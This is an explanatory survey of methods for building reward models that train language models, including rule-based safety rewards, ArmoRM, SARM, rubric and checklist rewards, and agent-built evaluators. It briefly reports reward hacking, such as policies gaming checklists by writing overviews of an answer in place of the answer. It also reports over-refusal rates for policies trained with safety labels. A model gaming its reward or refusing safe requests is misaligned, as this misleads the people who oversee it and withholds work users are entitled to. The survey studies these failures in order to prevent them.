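OpenAI used added scores in commercial products from the launch of GPT-4 through GPT-4o mini, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. In this method, described by Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, a safety policy is broken into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "it contains a short apology" or "it judges the user". A language model grades each proposition, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a feature. The researchers chose narrow statements because language models graded them more accurately than they could apply a whole policy at once. The largest grader was right about 94% of the time and the smallest about 44%.

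The total reward is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness plus a weighted sum of the features. To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four answers to each prompt. For a request that the policy says to refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. The rules determine which answer should rank above which, so nobody has to label the pairs. For each pair, the penalty is

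max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

where R is the total reward. If the better answer scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.6, the penalty is 0.6, and it reaches zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Because the formula uses the total reward, the fit takes account of what the helpfulness model already gets right, and the rules need only make up the difference. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The human labelling consisted of 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's prompts.

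Human evaluators found that the policy trained with the rules avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and avoided refusing safe requests in 97.0%. A policy trained with human safety labels was never unsafe but refused about 15% of safe requests. Mu and colleagues combine the two rates into a single F1 score, which was 97.1 for the policy trained with the rules, 91.7 for the one trained with human labels, and 95.8 for one trained only for helpfulness. The rules therefore improved on helpfulness training alone by little more than the margin of error. Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, evenly spaced from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for forbidden content. The hand-set weights generally led to more refusals of safe requests than fitted weights did, but they could make the policy safer.

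### Weighting rules by how much their scores vary

*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets weights without fitting them to human choices. It selects ten safety rules from a pool of 100 with help from GPT-4, so people only partly designed the list. A large Llama model rated about 70,000 pairs of answers on each of the ten rules, and a smaller network learned to reproduce those ratings.

They then measured the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is low when most answers get the same rating and high when the ratings are spread evenly:

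H = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the share of answers with rating z. On one of the two datasets, a rule's entropy H had a correlation of −0.96 with its accuracy, which is how often it rated the human-preferred answer higher. Rules with more evenly spread ratings tended to be less accurate. ENCORE therefore makes each rule's weight proportional to exp(−H/2) and scales the weights to add up to 1.

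Suppose one rule gives 90% of answers a 1 and the rest a 0, while another spreads its ratings evenly over ten values. With natural logarithms, their entropies are about 0.33 and 2.30. If these were the only two rules, the first would get a weight of about 0.73 and the second about 0.27.

Li and colleagues argue that ordinary preference training would push such high-entropy rules towards zero weight anyway. Training changes a rule's weight in proportion to a sum over all pairs of answers. Each term is the difference between the rule's two ratings, multiplied by a measure of how badly the current total score fits the human choice. If the rule's ratings are unrelated to which answer people preferred, the differences are positive about as often as negative, so the terms cancel and a weight that starts near zero stays there.

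The cancellation argument is sound for a rule whose ratings are random, but high entropy doesn't imply randomness. The proof in the extended version, *ENCORE* (2025), wrongly treats a rule with evenly spread ratings as effectively random. A rule's ratings could be spread evenly between 0.6 and 1 for good answers and between 0 and 0.5 for bad ones, giving it high entropy and perfect accuracy. A rule that rated every answer the same would have zero entropy and get the largest weight, though it could never separate two answers. Li and colleagues consider constant ratings unlikely in practice.

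The case for ENCORE therefore rests on the observed correlation, which held at −0.89 when the number of rules doubled to 20. All 20 were safety rules, so the pattern may not carry over to dimensions such as style, where useful ratings may well be spread out.

On RewardBench's safety questions, ENCORE's weights reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights chosen by a trained network. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five groups of questions. Equal weights were already a strong choice, since a single rule picked at random reached only 76.4%.

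### When adding is the wrong operation

A weighted sum lets a gain on any score offset a loss on any other at a fixed rate. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI method, used for GPT-5, that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. If an answer's safety score is 0, its reward stays at 0 however helpful it is. If the two scores were added instead, raising the answer's helpfulness from 0.2 to 1.0 would raise the reward by 0.8, so training would still push the policy to make dangerous answers more useful.

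Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, assume only that a better rating on one criterion never lowers the overall judgement. They prove that for some preferences that meet this assumption, every weighted sum has an error of the same order as random guessing. They also prove that a weighted sum fitted to unbalanced data can make the less important of two criteria seem more important.

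These are worst cases. On hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, Kitch and Shah's more flexible method cut the error that a better model could remove by as much as 69% compared with a weighted sum, but they call the benefit modest next to the noise in the ratings. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) found even less to gain in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, which tested several ways of combining scores from ten language-model judges. A plain average explained 49.8% of the variation in overall preference scores. A model that passed each judge's score through its own fitted curve before adding explained 57.5%, and a neural network that could also capture interactions between judges explained 57.8%. A language model playing 14 personas supplied the preference scores, so interactions might matter more for real people's preferences. For most dimensions a sum is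 probably good enough, and safety is the clearest exception.

### What a short list of features keeps out

The designers of these systems also argue that choosing the features in advance makes the reward less likely to depend on accidental patterns. A standard reward model can learn any pattern that separates chosen from rejected answers in its data, such as a greater number of bullet points. A sum of a few chosen features has no coefficient for bullet points. Go and colleagues argue that this limits reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward, because every coefficient belongs to a feature people chose as meaningful. In their overoptimisation tests, the compositional models held up better than the standard one.

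The protection depends on how good the modules are. If the language model that scores "sufficient detail" gives higher scores to answers with bullet points, the reward will count bullet points as detail, much as detail may have been counted as factuality. Designers can also include a risky feature deliberately. Go and colleagues gave length its own coefficient, which came out positive, so a longer answer scores higher even if nothing else about it improves. A short list of features also excludes good qualities along with accidental ones. None of the 13 features covers humour, for example, so a good joke can affect the reward only indirectly.

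RewardAgent and OpenAI's rules get less of this protection because both include a standard reward model's score in the sum, and that model can still reward whatever pattern it has learned. The modules can outweigh it only on the dimensions they cover. Mu and colleagues deliberately leave subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay, to the learned model because, they write, explicit rules for such tasks are hard to define. When they trained on the rules alone for safety-related prompts, the policy refused slightly more safe requests.

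## The case for learning the dimensions inside one model

A single network trained on human choices needs no list of features, so it can learn any quality that leads people to prefer one answer to another, including humour. It can also score an answer in one pass, whereas RewardAgent may first have to run a router, a web search and some code. Researchers can examine the trained network's internals to find out what it learned.

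In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) object to methods like Go and colleagues' because choosing features in advance limits what anyone can discover. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 32 features in each of seven preference datasets and had GPT-5 describe them. In one dataset, an answer's win rate was 34 points lower when it emphasised sustainability. Few designers would have included sustainability in a list of dimensions, and fewer still would have counted it as a fault. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while annotators in two other datasets disliked them.

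The features achieved 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance, so the reward model had also learned things that even a learned list of features missed. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their text embeddings were unlikely to capture correctness. Their results therefore don't weaken the case for a separate fact-checking module.

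### ArmoRM: named ratings and learned weights

Single-network designs differ in how much people still specify. People specify the most in ArmoRM, which RewardAgent uses as its ordinary reward model. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built it from eight datasets in which people or language models had already rated answers on named scales. Ordinary preference training discards much of this detail. For example, a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 gets the same training label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

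Wang and colleagues froze a standard reward model built on Llama 3 8B and fitted a new final layer with 19 outputs, each predicting one rating, such as correctness, honesty or code readability. No answer had all 19 ratings, so they left the missing ones out of the fit.

A second small network, called a gating network, reads the frozen model's internal vector for the prompt and produces 19 weights. The weights can't be negative, and they add up to 1. The reward for answer y to prompt x is

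R(x, y) = Σ gᵢ(x) · r′ᵢ(x, y)

where gᵢ is the weight for output i and r′ᵢ is that output after a correction for length. Suppose there were only two outputs, and an answer scored 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. For a maths question, the gating network might weight them 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a reward of 0.74. For a question about explosives, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would give 0.32. The gating network learns its weights from ordinary preference pairs, and it adds almost no cost because the model computes the prompt's vector anyway.

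Wang and colleagues used the length correction because most of the ratings rose with verbosity. They subtracted a multiple of the predicted verbosity rating from each output, choosing the multiple so that the corrected output had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the model it started from and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Most of the gain was in reasoning and deliberately tricky chat. It's unclear how much of the gain came from splitting the reward into dimensions, because ArmoRM also learned from the ratings and from ten preference datasets, and no ablation separates these causes.

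The named outputs also explain less than they seem to. Two score helpfulness, one trained on human ratings and the other on GPT-4's, and others score overall quality. If most of the weight falls on "overall score", a team can still split the reward exactly into named parts but learns almost nothing from doing so.

Researchers can also examine the layers before a network's outputs. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for this, tracked how the gap between two answers' scores develops from layer to layer. In a scalar model from Skywork, the gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it did so earlier on average and much less consistently. These measurements show where the preference appears in the network, but only causal tests can show whether ArmoRM's named outputs produce it.

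### DMoERM: experts joined before they give scores

Quan (2024) also names the dimensions by hand in *DMoERM*, but uses a language model to label them and a small network to combine them. A router assigns each prompt to one of five tasks, such as roleplay or text creation. Quan divides each task into "capability points", which for roleplay include empathy, conversational sense and richness of content. Baidu's Ernie Bot compares pairs of answers on each point, once in each order, and Quan keeps only the pairs for which both comparisons give the same result. Quan then trains one LoRA expert per point on these labels.

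The router is used because a single network did not learn all the tasks well. A reward model trained only on roleplay ranked 56.7% of roleplay pairs correctly, and adding data from two other tasks lowered this to 52.0%. The base model had only 1.8 billion parameters, so mixing tasks may reduce accuracy less in larger networks.

Quan removes the experts' scoring layers, joins their internal vectors end to end and feeds them to a small network that produces the reward. He expects the vectors to carry relationships between the points that would be lost if each expert only scored its own point. Accuracy on roleplay rose from 56% to 68% when the experts were added. Across all tasks, DMoERM beat the alternatives by 6 to 8 points.

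The drawback is that the reward no longer splits into parts. A team could restore an expert's scoring layer and find that an answer did badly on empathy, but they could not tell how much this lowered the reward. DMoERM also needs more than a single pass, because every expert alters the network's layers and has to process the text separately.

### Experts without names

In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) train experts without naming any dimensions. The experts are several scoring layers on one frozen network, and a router weights them for each prompt. The model learns only from ordinary preference pairs. Standard training produced experts that behaved almost identically, so the researchers added penalties for spreading one prompt over many experts, neglecting some experts altogether, and having experts with correlated preferences.

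They tested the penalties on Reddit questions from four categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. With the penalties, 84.8% of the prompts routed most strongly to an expert came from that expert's main category, compared with 60.8% without them. Overall accuracy was lower with the penalties, at 70.2% compared with 72.9%.

The unnamed experts were easy to redirect towards qualities that nobody had listed. A version trained on general preference data chose the right answer in 80.6% of test pairs after its router learned from 50 examples of a preference for humour and entertainment. ArmoRM, which has no output for humour, stayed at 14.3%. Its accuracy also didn't change on four of the other six qualities tested, so the adaptation method may not have suited it.

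But these experts specialise in different kinds of prompt, whereas an evaluator module judges one aspect of the answer. If the cooking expert gives a recipe a low score, a team doesn't know whether the tone or the oven temperature was at fault.

### SARM: a weighted sum of learned features

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, makes two objections to hand-named dimensions. First, rating answers on many dimensions costs more than choosing the better of two, and raters' subjective differences add noise. Second, the score for each dimension is opaque, because a helpfulness score of 0.4 doesn't show what was unhelpful. The second objection applies equally to the modules of Go and colleagues, but is weaker against the written analyses of the Structural Reward Model.

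The paper's alternative, SARM, starts with a sparse autoencoder trained on 50 million sequences of web text. Its input is the vector that the middle layer of a Llama model produces at the end of a sentence. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the autoencoder turns the vector's 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features and sets all but the 192 most active to zero.

The developers then discard the upper half of the language model and attach the autoencoder to the lower half. The reward is

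r = Σ zᵢ · wᵢ

where zᵢ is the activity of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. Training on ordinary preference pairs adjusts these weights and the lower half of the language model, but not the autoencoder. Finally, GPT-4o reads passages that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. One feature, which it linked to calculations and programming, has a weight of 0.000801, so an activity of 500 would add about 0.40 to the reward.

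Developers can also change a single weight without retraining. When the SARM team changed the weight of a safety-related feature, scores rose for good answers to safety prompts and hardly changed elsewhere.

The table compares SARM with some of its baselines on RewardBench 2.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Overall | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARM-4B | 4.3 | 73.6 | 68.5 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 27 | 72.5 | 75.6 |
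| GPT-4.1 | not public | 72.3 | 82.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B | 70 | 72.2 | 80.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.5 | 71.8 | 69.7 |
| ArmoRM | 7.5 | 66.5 | 65.7 |
| SARM-3B | 2.7 | 64.2 | 58.6 |
| SARM-2B | 2.0 | 62.5 | 55.6 |

SARM-4B has the highest overall score of the models tested, with little more than half the parameters of the Skywork model. Its score on factuality, where a module with access to outside evidence can help most, is much less impressive. The two smaller SARM versions scored below every baseline.

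Replacing the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, trained on the preference data, cut SARM-4B's score to 68.4. The learned features therefore help within this design. The paper doesn't test an ordinary scalar reward model on the same half of the network, so it doesn't show whether the whole design helps or hurts performance. When Wang, Mu and colleagues trained SARM on a different dataset, it reached 75.7% accuracy, well below the 83.5% of a plain model with a single score. That gap of nearly eight points is hard to dismiss, even though they were promoting a rival design.

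### Learned features need names, and the names may not last

A hand-designed module is named before it produces scores, but SARM's features are named afterwards, and some of the names fit badly. The SARM paper labels one feature "Ethical considerations", but the feature also activates on the passage "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Another feature, labelled as derogatory and offensive, also activates on advice about living frugally and using aliases. Even an accurate name can leave a lot unexplained. For example, the feature for calculations shows that an answer contains calculations, but not whether they are correct.

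Wang, Mu and colleagues measured how well such names fit. A language model judged whether each of 200 examples matched a feature's description, and the researchers correlated its judgements with the feature's activity. The average correlation was 0.09 for SARM and 0.38 for their own experts, where 1 is a perfect match. A team that relied on SARM's descriptions would often be wrong about what had changed the score.

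*SparseRM* (2025), which also builds a reward model on sparse-autoencoder features, has a similar difficulty. Its ten most prominent features for a truthfulness test include one described as "WRONG, untrue remarks", but also one for concluding or summarising statements. According to the paper, only four of the ten are directly related to judging whether a statement is correct.

A more basic problem is that a second team may not find the same features. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) rebuilt the autoencoder of Movva and colleagues and found it difficult to replicate the reported features, whichever embedding model or settings they used. Many of the features they found had nearly identical meanings. They added a second training objective to get more useful features, but on one dataset the six that best matched their descriptions were still all about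 lists or prose, including "written as narrative paragraphs, not a list" and "written as continuous prose, not a list".

Near-duplicate features make a reward harder to correct. If several features respond to bullet points, a developer who sets one weight to zero may leave the others rewarding bullet points. SARM uses a different autoencoder with thousands of times as many features, so this isn't a direct test of SARM. But Movva and colleagues found that larger sets of features were more redundant, which suggests that SARM's features may be redundant too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that an autoencoder's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. A team that retrains its autoencoder may therefore be unable to track one dimension over time, whereas a hand-written question about style stays the same.

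A network that learns whatever predicts human choices, without a list of dimensions, can learn to value humour, but Verhoeven and colleagues also found that it can learn unwanted preferences. They trained 25 reward models on different selections of the same preference data to compare how the models judged pairs they had and hadn't seen in training. On unseen pairs, the models relied too heavily on simple cues such as length and compliance with the request. On a dataset of answers from 21 language models, they also learned to favour the style of particular language models.

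### Models that write their own principles

Some recent generative reward models write a name with each judgement, so nobody has to name the features afterwards. *Beyond Length Scaling* presents Mix-GRM, which writes several principles for each comparison, such as accuracy or clarity, with a judgement and a verdict on each, and then gives an overall verdict. People design the format and the training examples, but they don't supply the list of principles.

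Mix-GRM's developers made two kinds of training example. For subjective questions, they sampled several assessments from a language model, merged the principles, removed duplicates and dropped the rarest. For questions with a correct answer, a language model first solved the problem, then used its solution to judge the answers on at most three principles. Mix-GRM learned from 9,000 examples, then went through reinforcement learning on another 21,000. The reward depended only on whether its final verdict matched the label.

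The results are evidence against applying a fixed, broad list to every answer, as the Structural Reward Model does. Before reinforcement learning, a version trained only on the broad assessments scored 1.1 points higher than an ordinary generative model on subjective questions, but 2.0 points lower on questions with a correct answer. A version trained only to solve the problem first scored 2.3 points lower on subjective questions and 0.6 points higher on questions with a correct answer. The version trained on a mix of the two improved on both kinds of question, and reinforcement learning strengthened its tendency to match the kind of assessment to the question.

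Mix-GRM averaged 79.4% over five benchmarks, compared with 76.5% for Skywork's scalar model. Nearly all of that lead came from RM-Bench and RMB, and the scalar model scored higher on RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The paper scores RewardBench 2 by comparing pairs, so its scores on that benchmark can't be compared with SARM's. Mix-GRM is also slower than a scalar model.

Mix-GRM chooses its own principles, so faults remain hard to count, as they are with free-form critiques. Reinforcement learning rewarded only the final verdict, so the model was not penalised for misjudging one principle as long as its overall choice was right.

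## The case for having models write the evaluators

Go and colleagues chose their 13 features by hand, but they suggested that language models could also "discover the component features" behind human preferences. Several groups have since tried this. They keep the separate, readable evaluators of the hand-designed systems and have a language model write the criteria, the checking code or both.

*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct follow-up. GPT-4o compares each text in a dataset with five others and proposes yes-or-no features that set it apart. The method removes near-duplicates and drops features found in fewer than 5% of the texts. It then builds a list one feature at a time, adding whichever feature most helps a Llama model predict the texts. Preference models built on these features were about as accurate and robust as models built on Go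 and colleagues' hand-chosen features. The method automates the choice of features, but it still uses the same list for every prompt in the dataset.

### A rubric for each prompt

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a separate rubric, a list of criteria that an answer either meets or fails, for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions. One question was how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man in the first four hours to treat dangerously acidic blood. The model that wrote the rubric could read a reference answer, which gives the full correction as 780 mEq (a unit of dose) but recommends starting with about 150 mEq.

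| Criterion (shortened) | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then adjusts for safety | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
| Notes severe acidosis that calls for caution | Optional | 0.3 |
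| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The model assigns the labels, and Gunjal and colleagues set one weight per label by hand. A judge model then marks each criterion cⱼ as 1 (met) or 0 (not met), and the reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the criterion's weight. The weights here add up to 5.3. An answer that applied the formula to the right values but recommended all 780 mEq at once might meet only the first and fifth criteria, which gives 1.7 / 5.3, or about 0.32. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with different numbers of criteria.

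In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10. This version performed best overall, but its reward can no longer be separated into scores for each criterion. The rubric lists the criteria, but their weights depend on the judge.

Gunjal and colleagues used the single-rating version to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with rubrics from different sources. They tested the results on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that grades answers against criteria written by physicians.

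| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by a model with access to reference answers did at least as well as the physicians' rubrics, which strongly supports automating the work. But much of the gain came from the reference answers. Showing the judge a reference answer without a rubric improved the score by 7.8 points, almost as much as giving it a rubric written without a reference answer.

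Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same generic criteria, such as conciseness and correct information, for every prompt. These did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, because generic criteria miss what a particular prompt requires. This is some evidence against fixed lists like Go and colleagues', but the generic criteria all had equal weight, whereas Go and colleagues fitted their weights to human choices.

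### Checklists with programs attached

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, generated checklists for 130,000 instructions that people had given to chatbots. For each instruction, small models wrote answers of varying quality. A larger model then listed the ways an answer could fail and rated each item's importance from 0 to 100. The design of the Structural Reward Model also started from failures, but a team of people sorted them into five dimensions for all prompts.

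A judge model scores the answer from 0 to 100 on each item, and the system averages 25 such scores to reduce noise. As in RewardAgent, a model also writes a program for any item that code can check exactly. The system then averages the program's result, 0 or 100, with the judge's score. This is an odd way to treat an exact check, because an item that fails it still scores 45 if the judge gives 90.

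The total is an average weighted by importance. Viswanathan and colleagues used it to pick the better of two answers to each instruction, then trained a policy to prefer those answers. The table shows results on two benchmarks that measure how well a model follows detailed instructions.

| Source of the reward | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Same judge, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 |
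| Same judge, four fixed aspects | 74.6 | 80.0 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 |

The second and fifth rows use the same judge in nearly the same way, so the checklists probably account for most of the difference between them. Checklists were also the only reward source that improved the policy on all five benchmarks in the paper. But they suit tests of explicit constraints particularly well, and a Skywork reward model did much better on AlpacaEval, which tests general assistance.

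Viswanathan and colleagues describe their method as an "extreme mixture-of-evaluators", because each checklist item works as a small evaluator and each instruction gets its own set. They still wrote one requirement by hand and added it to every checklist with the maximum weight, because early policies gamed the checklists by writing overviews of an answer instead of the answer. This requirement, for a direct answer in a suitable tone, is close to the style dimension that other teams design by hand.

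### RLAR: writing or borrowing an evaluator for each query

Some answers need no judge because a program can check the final number or run the code. But a correct result may still rest on bad reasoning, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, concludes that rubric rewards complement such checks rather than merely replacing them. A system that handles many kinds of query therefore has to choose which kind of evaluator to use for each one.

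Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, give this decision to a language model agent. The agent starts with a library that contains one general reward model. For each query, it decides whether the library already has a suitable evaluator. If so, it selects one. If not, it adds one in either of two ways:

- It writes a Python script, for example to extract the final number from a maths answer or to run submitted code against tests.
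- It searches the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a specialised reward model, downloads it and writes the code needed to call it.

RLAR raised a Llama policy's average score across maths, coding, translation and chat from 37.8 to 41.7, and a Qwen policy's from 29.1 to 47.2. Training with GPT-5 as the only judge brought them to 39.9 and 45.9, and used about five times as many paid tokens as RLAR. Training with one hand-picked reward for each domain brought them to 33.6 and 44.4.

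The last comparison is a weak test of hand design. The hand-chosen rewards were very simple, and the Llama policy performed worse after training on them than before. Its score on grade-school maths fell from 60.5 to 42.4 even though the maths reward was based on whether the final number was right, so something other than the choice of evaluator may have gone wrong.

In the ablations, removing the script-writing step lowered maths and coding scores significantly, and removing the downloaded models hurt chat and translation. Choosing evaluators from the finished library at random made the policy worse on almost every test. Feng, Wang and colleagues tested selection separately by asking the agent to pick one of 50 existing reward models for each of 400 items from RewardBench 2. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, the chosen models were right 90.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the best single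 model (a difference of about 13 items) and 78.4% for random choice. Averaging the scores of all 50 models gave only 51.5%, so adding more evaluators without selecting among them can greatly reduce accuracy.

RLAR's agent wrote 118 scripts, of which 112 ran, but 96.4% of the calls during training went to existing reward models, and one general model received more than half of all calls. These figures are hard to reconcile with the first ablation, because maths and coding made up about half of the training data. They may come from a different mix of tasks, since the appendix that reports them also discusses essay writing, which the main experiments leave out. If they describe the main experiments, RLAR mostly chose among evaluators that other people had trained.

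### Reward Engine: testing an evaluator before using it

A script can run without errors and still check the wrong thing. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for office work done by AI agents. Several language models draft criteria for a task, and another turns each criterion into a check, which is either code or a judgement by a model. Each check records its evidence. In one example, an agent's weekly report gives a completion rate of 92%, but the source spreadsheet gives 78%, so the check records "expected 78%, observed 92%: fail".

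Before using the checks, the system attacks them with three kinds of test case: correct outputs, outputs with a deliberate error, and near misses. Separate models label each case without seeing the checks. When a check disagrees with a label, the system drafts a repair and accepts it only if three conditions hold:

- Every case on which the evaluator already agreed with the label still agrees.
- At least one new failure now agrees.
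- No case is left without a clear judgement.

Suppose an evaluator agrees with the labels on nine of twelve cases. The system would accept a repair that fixes one failure and breaks nothing, but it would reject a repair that fixes two failures and breaks one of the nine, even though that would raise the total to ten. Agreement with the labels on old cases therefore can't fall during these repairs. The system then freezes the evaluator while the agent uses it, so the agent's score can't rise because the evaluator changed.

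On two benchmarks of agent work, the finished evaluators did not reverse the benchmark grader's order for 82.3% and 80.5% of pairs of outputs, counting ties in the evaluators' favour. The system may have seen some of these outputs while building the evaluators. When the system chose among several outputs, the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all three attempts rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on one benchmark and from 78.4% to 83.7% on the other. Always delivering the output that the agent had revised in response to the checks gave 56.0% and 87.5%, so on this measure the feedback helped more than the selection did.

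None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the counterexample tests. Feng, Qi and colleagues also haven't used the evaluators as a reward in reinforcement learning. The acceptance rule is a sensible safeguard that teams could apply to hand-designed modules too, for instance when retraining one side branch of a Structural Reward Model.

### The argument for ending reward design by hand

*The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) makes the most ambitious case for automation. It discusses teams of learning agents, such as warehouse robots, where an engineer has to decide how much to reward each action and how to divide credit for joint work. Each added robot can require new reward terms and new tuning. If a person only describes the goal in a sentence and a language model writes the terms, the person's effort shouldn't grow with the number of robots.

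Su and colleagues rely mainly on earlier results for single agents. In Eureka, GPT-4 wrote reward code for 29 simulated robot tasks, and its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of them. This is evidence that models can design rewards, but GPT-4's rewards could be tested in a simulator, which can measure whether a robot walks. There is no equally clear measure of whether an answer has the right tone, so a model that writes a style evaluator gets much poorer feedback on its work.

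The claim about effort is a prediction that Su and colleagues haven't tested. They propose an experiment with teams of 2 to 50 agents that would record human design time, lines of reward code and the number of reward terms. They expect effort to stay constant when a model writes the rewards from one fixed prompt, and to grow at least in proportion to the number of agents when people write them. If both approaches scale similarly, they write, "the engineering benefit may be illusory". They also haven't run the other four experiments in the paper, which include a comparison of model-written and expert-written rewards for teams. In the near term, they expect engineers to keep refining model-written rewards.

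The argument concerns the number of agents, so applying it to evaluator modules means assuming that it also holds for the number of dimensions. Gunjal and colleagues' results make that assumption plausible for the task of writing criteria, since their models produced thousands of rubrics without a person drafting each one. The results provide much less evidence about how much effort it takes to check those rubrics.

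### Objections to generated evaluators

Like Mix-GRM's principles, criteria that differ between prompts are hard to count. Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset has about 155,000 criteria. One of them, "Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours", applies to a single patient, so a team can't use it to track dosing errors across all questions. The labels "essential" and "pitfall" don't help because they describe a criterion's importance, not its subject.

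One solution is to have the generator sort its criteria into broad areas. HealthBench's criteria also differ between conversations, but the benchmark reports a score for each of five such areas. Someone would have to choose the areas, though, which brings back part of the hand design. Another solution is to keep the generated evaluators and reuse them. In *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes named reward modules for robot control and stores them in a permanent pool. The system tracks how closely each module's reward follows the robot's performance, adjusts the module's weight accordingly, and returns to the previous pool if a round of changes fails. Its margin over earlier systems that rewrite the whole reward each time was 25.2% on movement tasks and 6.6% on manipulation tasks. Generated modules can therefore be as persistent as hand-designed ones, at least where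 a simulator supplies a measure of success.

A generator can also miss what an expert knows. Gunjal and colleagues trained a policy with and without the pitfall criteria in their rubrics, and it scored 37.2% either way. They suggest that predicting the most common or serious mistakes often takes human intuition and domain expertise. Counterexamples don't solve this problem, because Reward Engine can't test a requirement that none of its models proposed. But the difference between models and experts may be shrinking. In a slightly different setup, the policy scored 34.2% with rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers and 34.8% with the physicians' rubrics, and much stronger models are now available.

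The objection about checking is harder to answer. RLAR's basic test checks that a script runs on a made-up example and returns a number. Its library includes rule-based scripts named "Clarity" and "Originality-Penalty", but a short rule probably can't measure either. For downloaded models, RLAR relies on their developers' descriptions, which Feng, Wang and colleagues admit can be outdated or manipulated. Reward Engine tests more thoroughly, but its labels also come from language models, and nobody has measured their accuracy. Its acceptance rule protects agreement with these labels whether or not they are correct.

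People could check the criteria themselves, but that would take far more work than checking a hand-designed system. An expert can review Go and colleagues' 13 questions in an afternoon. Reading the 155,000 medical criteria at ten seconds each would take about 430 hours.

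## Whether the evaluators' output explains the final score

An expert can approve all 13 of Go and colleagues' questions without learning whether the answers explain the reward. Advocates of evaluator modules promise this explanation. The repairs Liu and colleagues have in mind will work only if the fault named in a side branch's text is the one that lowered the score.

### What each way of joining guarantees

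Text fusion lets a person read the modules' output, but it doesn't guarantee that this output explains the final score. The Structural Reward Model's final network takes the original answer as input along with the five analyses, so its score can reflect an analysis, contradict it or not depend on it at all. Suppose the fact-checking branch reports an error and the answer gets a low score. The score may be low because of the error or because the answer is too short, and the printed text would be the same in both cases.

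A weighted sum splits the reward exactly into each module's contribution, so changing one module's output changes the reward by a known amount, whatever the other modules do. In this narrow sense, the output is a cause of the reward. But the sum doesn't explain why the module produced that output, as the low factuality value for "Robots" showed.

A reward model that fuses its modules' text doesn't show how that text leads to the score. A weighted sum does show how the modules' numbers produce the score, but not how each module got its number from the answer. DMoERM joins its experts' internal vectors, so it shows neither step.

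A module's number can depend on things that have little to do with its dimension. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels but kept their definitions, so the description that had the top number now had the bottom one. A judge that followed the definitions would give equivalent scores once the numbers were converted back. Instead, the judges' scores changed more than they did between repeated runs with the same numbering, and no judge was fully immune. This matters for Go and colleagues' scales for faults such as repetition, where a high number is good.

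An evaluator's score also depends on the version of the model behind it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models grade the same Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did. A team that saw its style scores drop after such an update to the evaluator could easily blame the policy.

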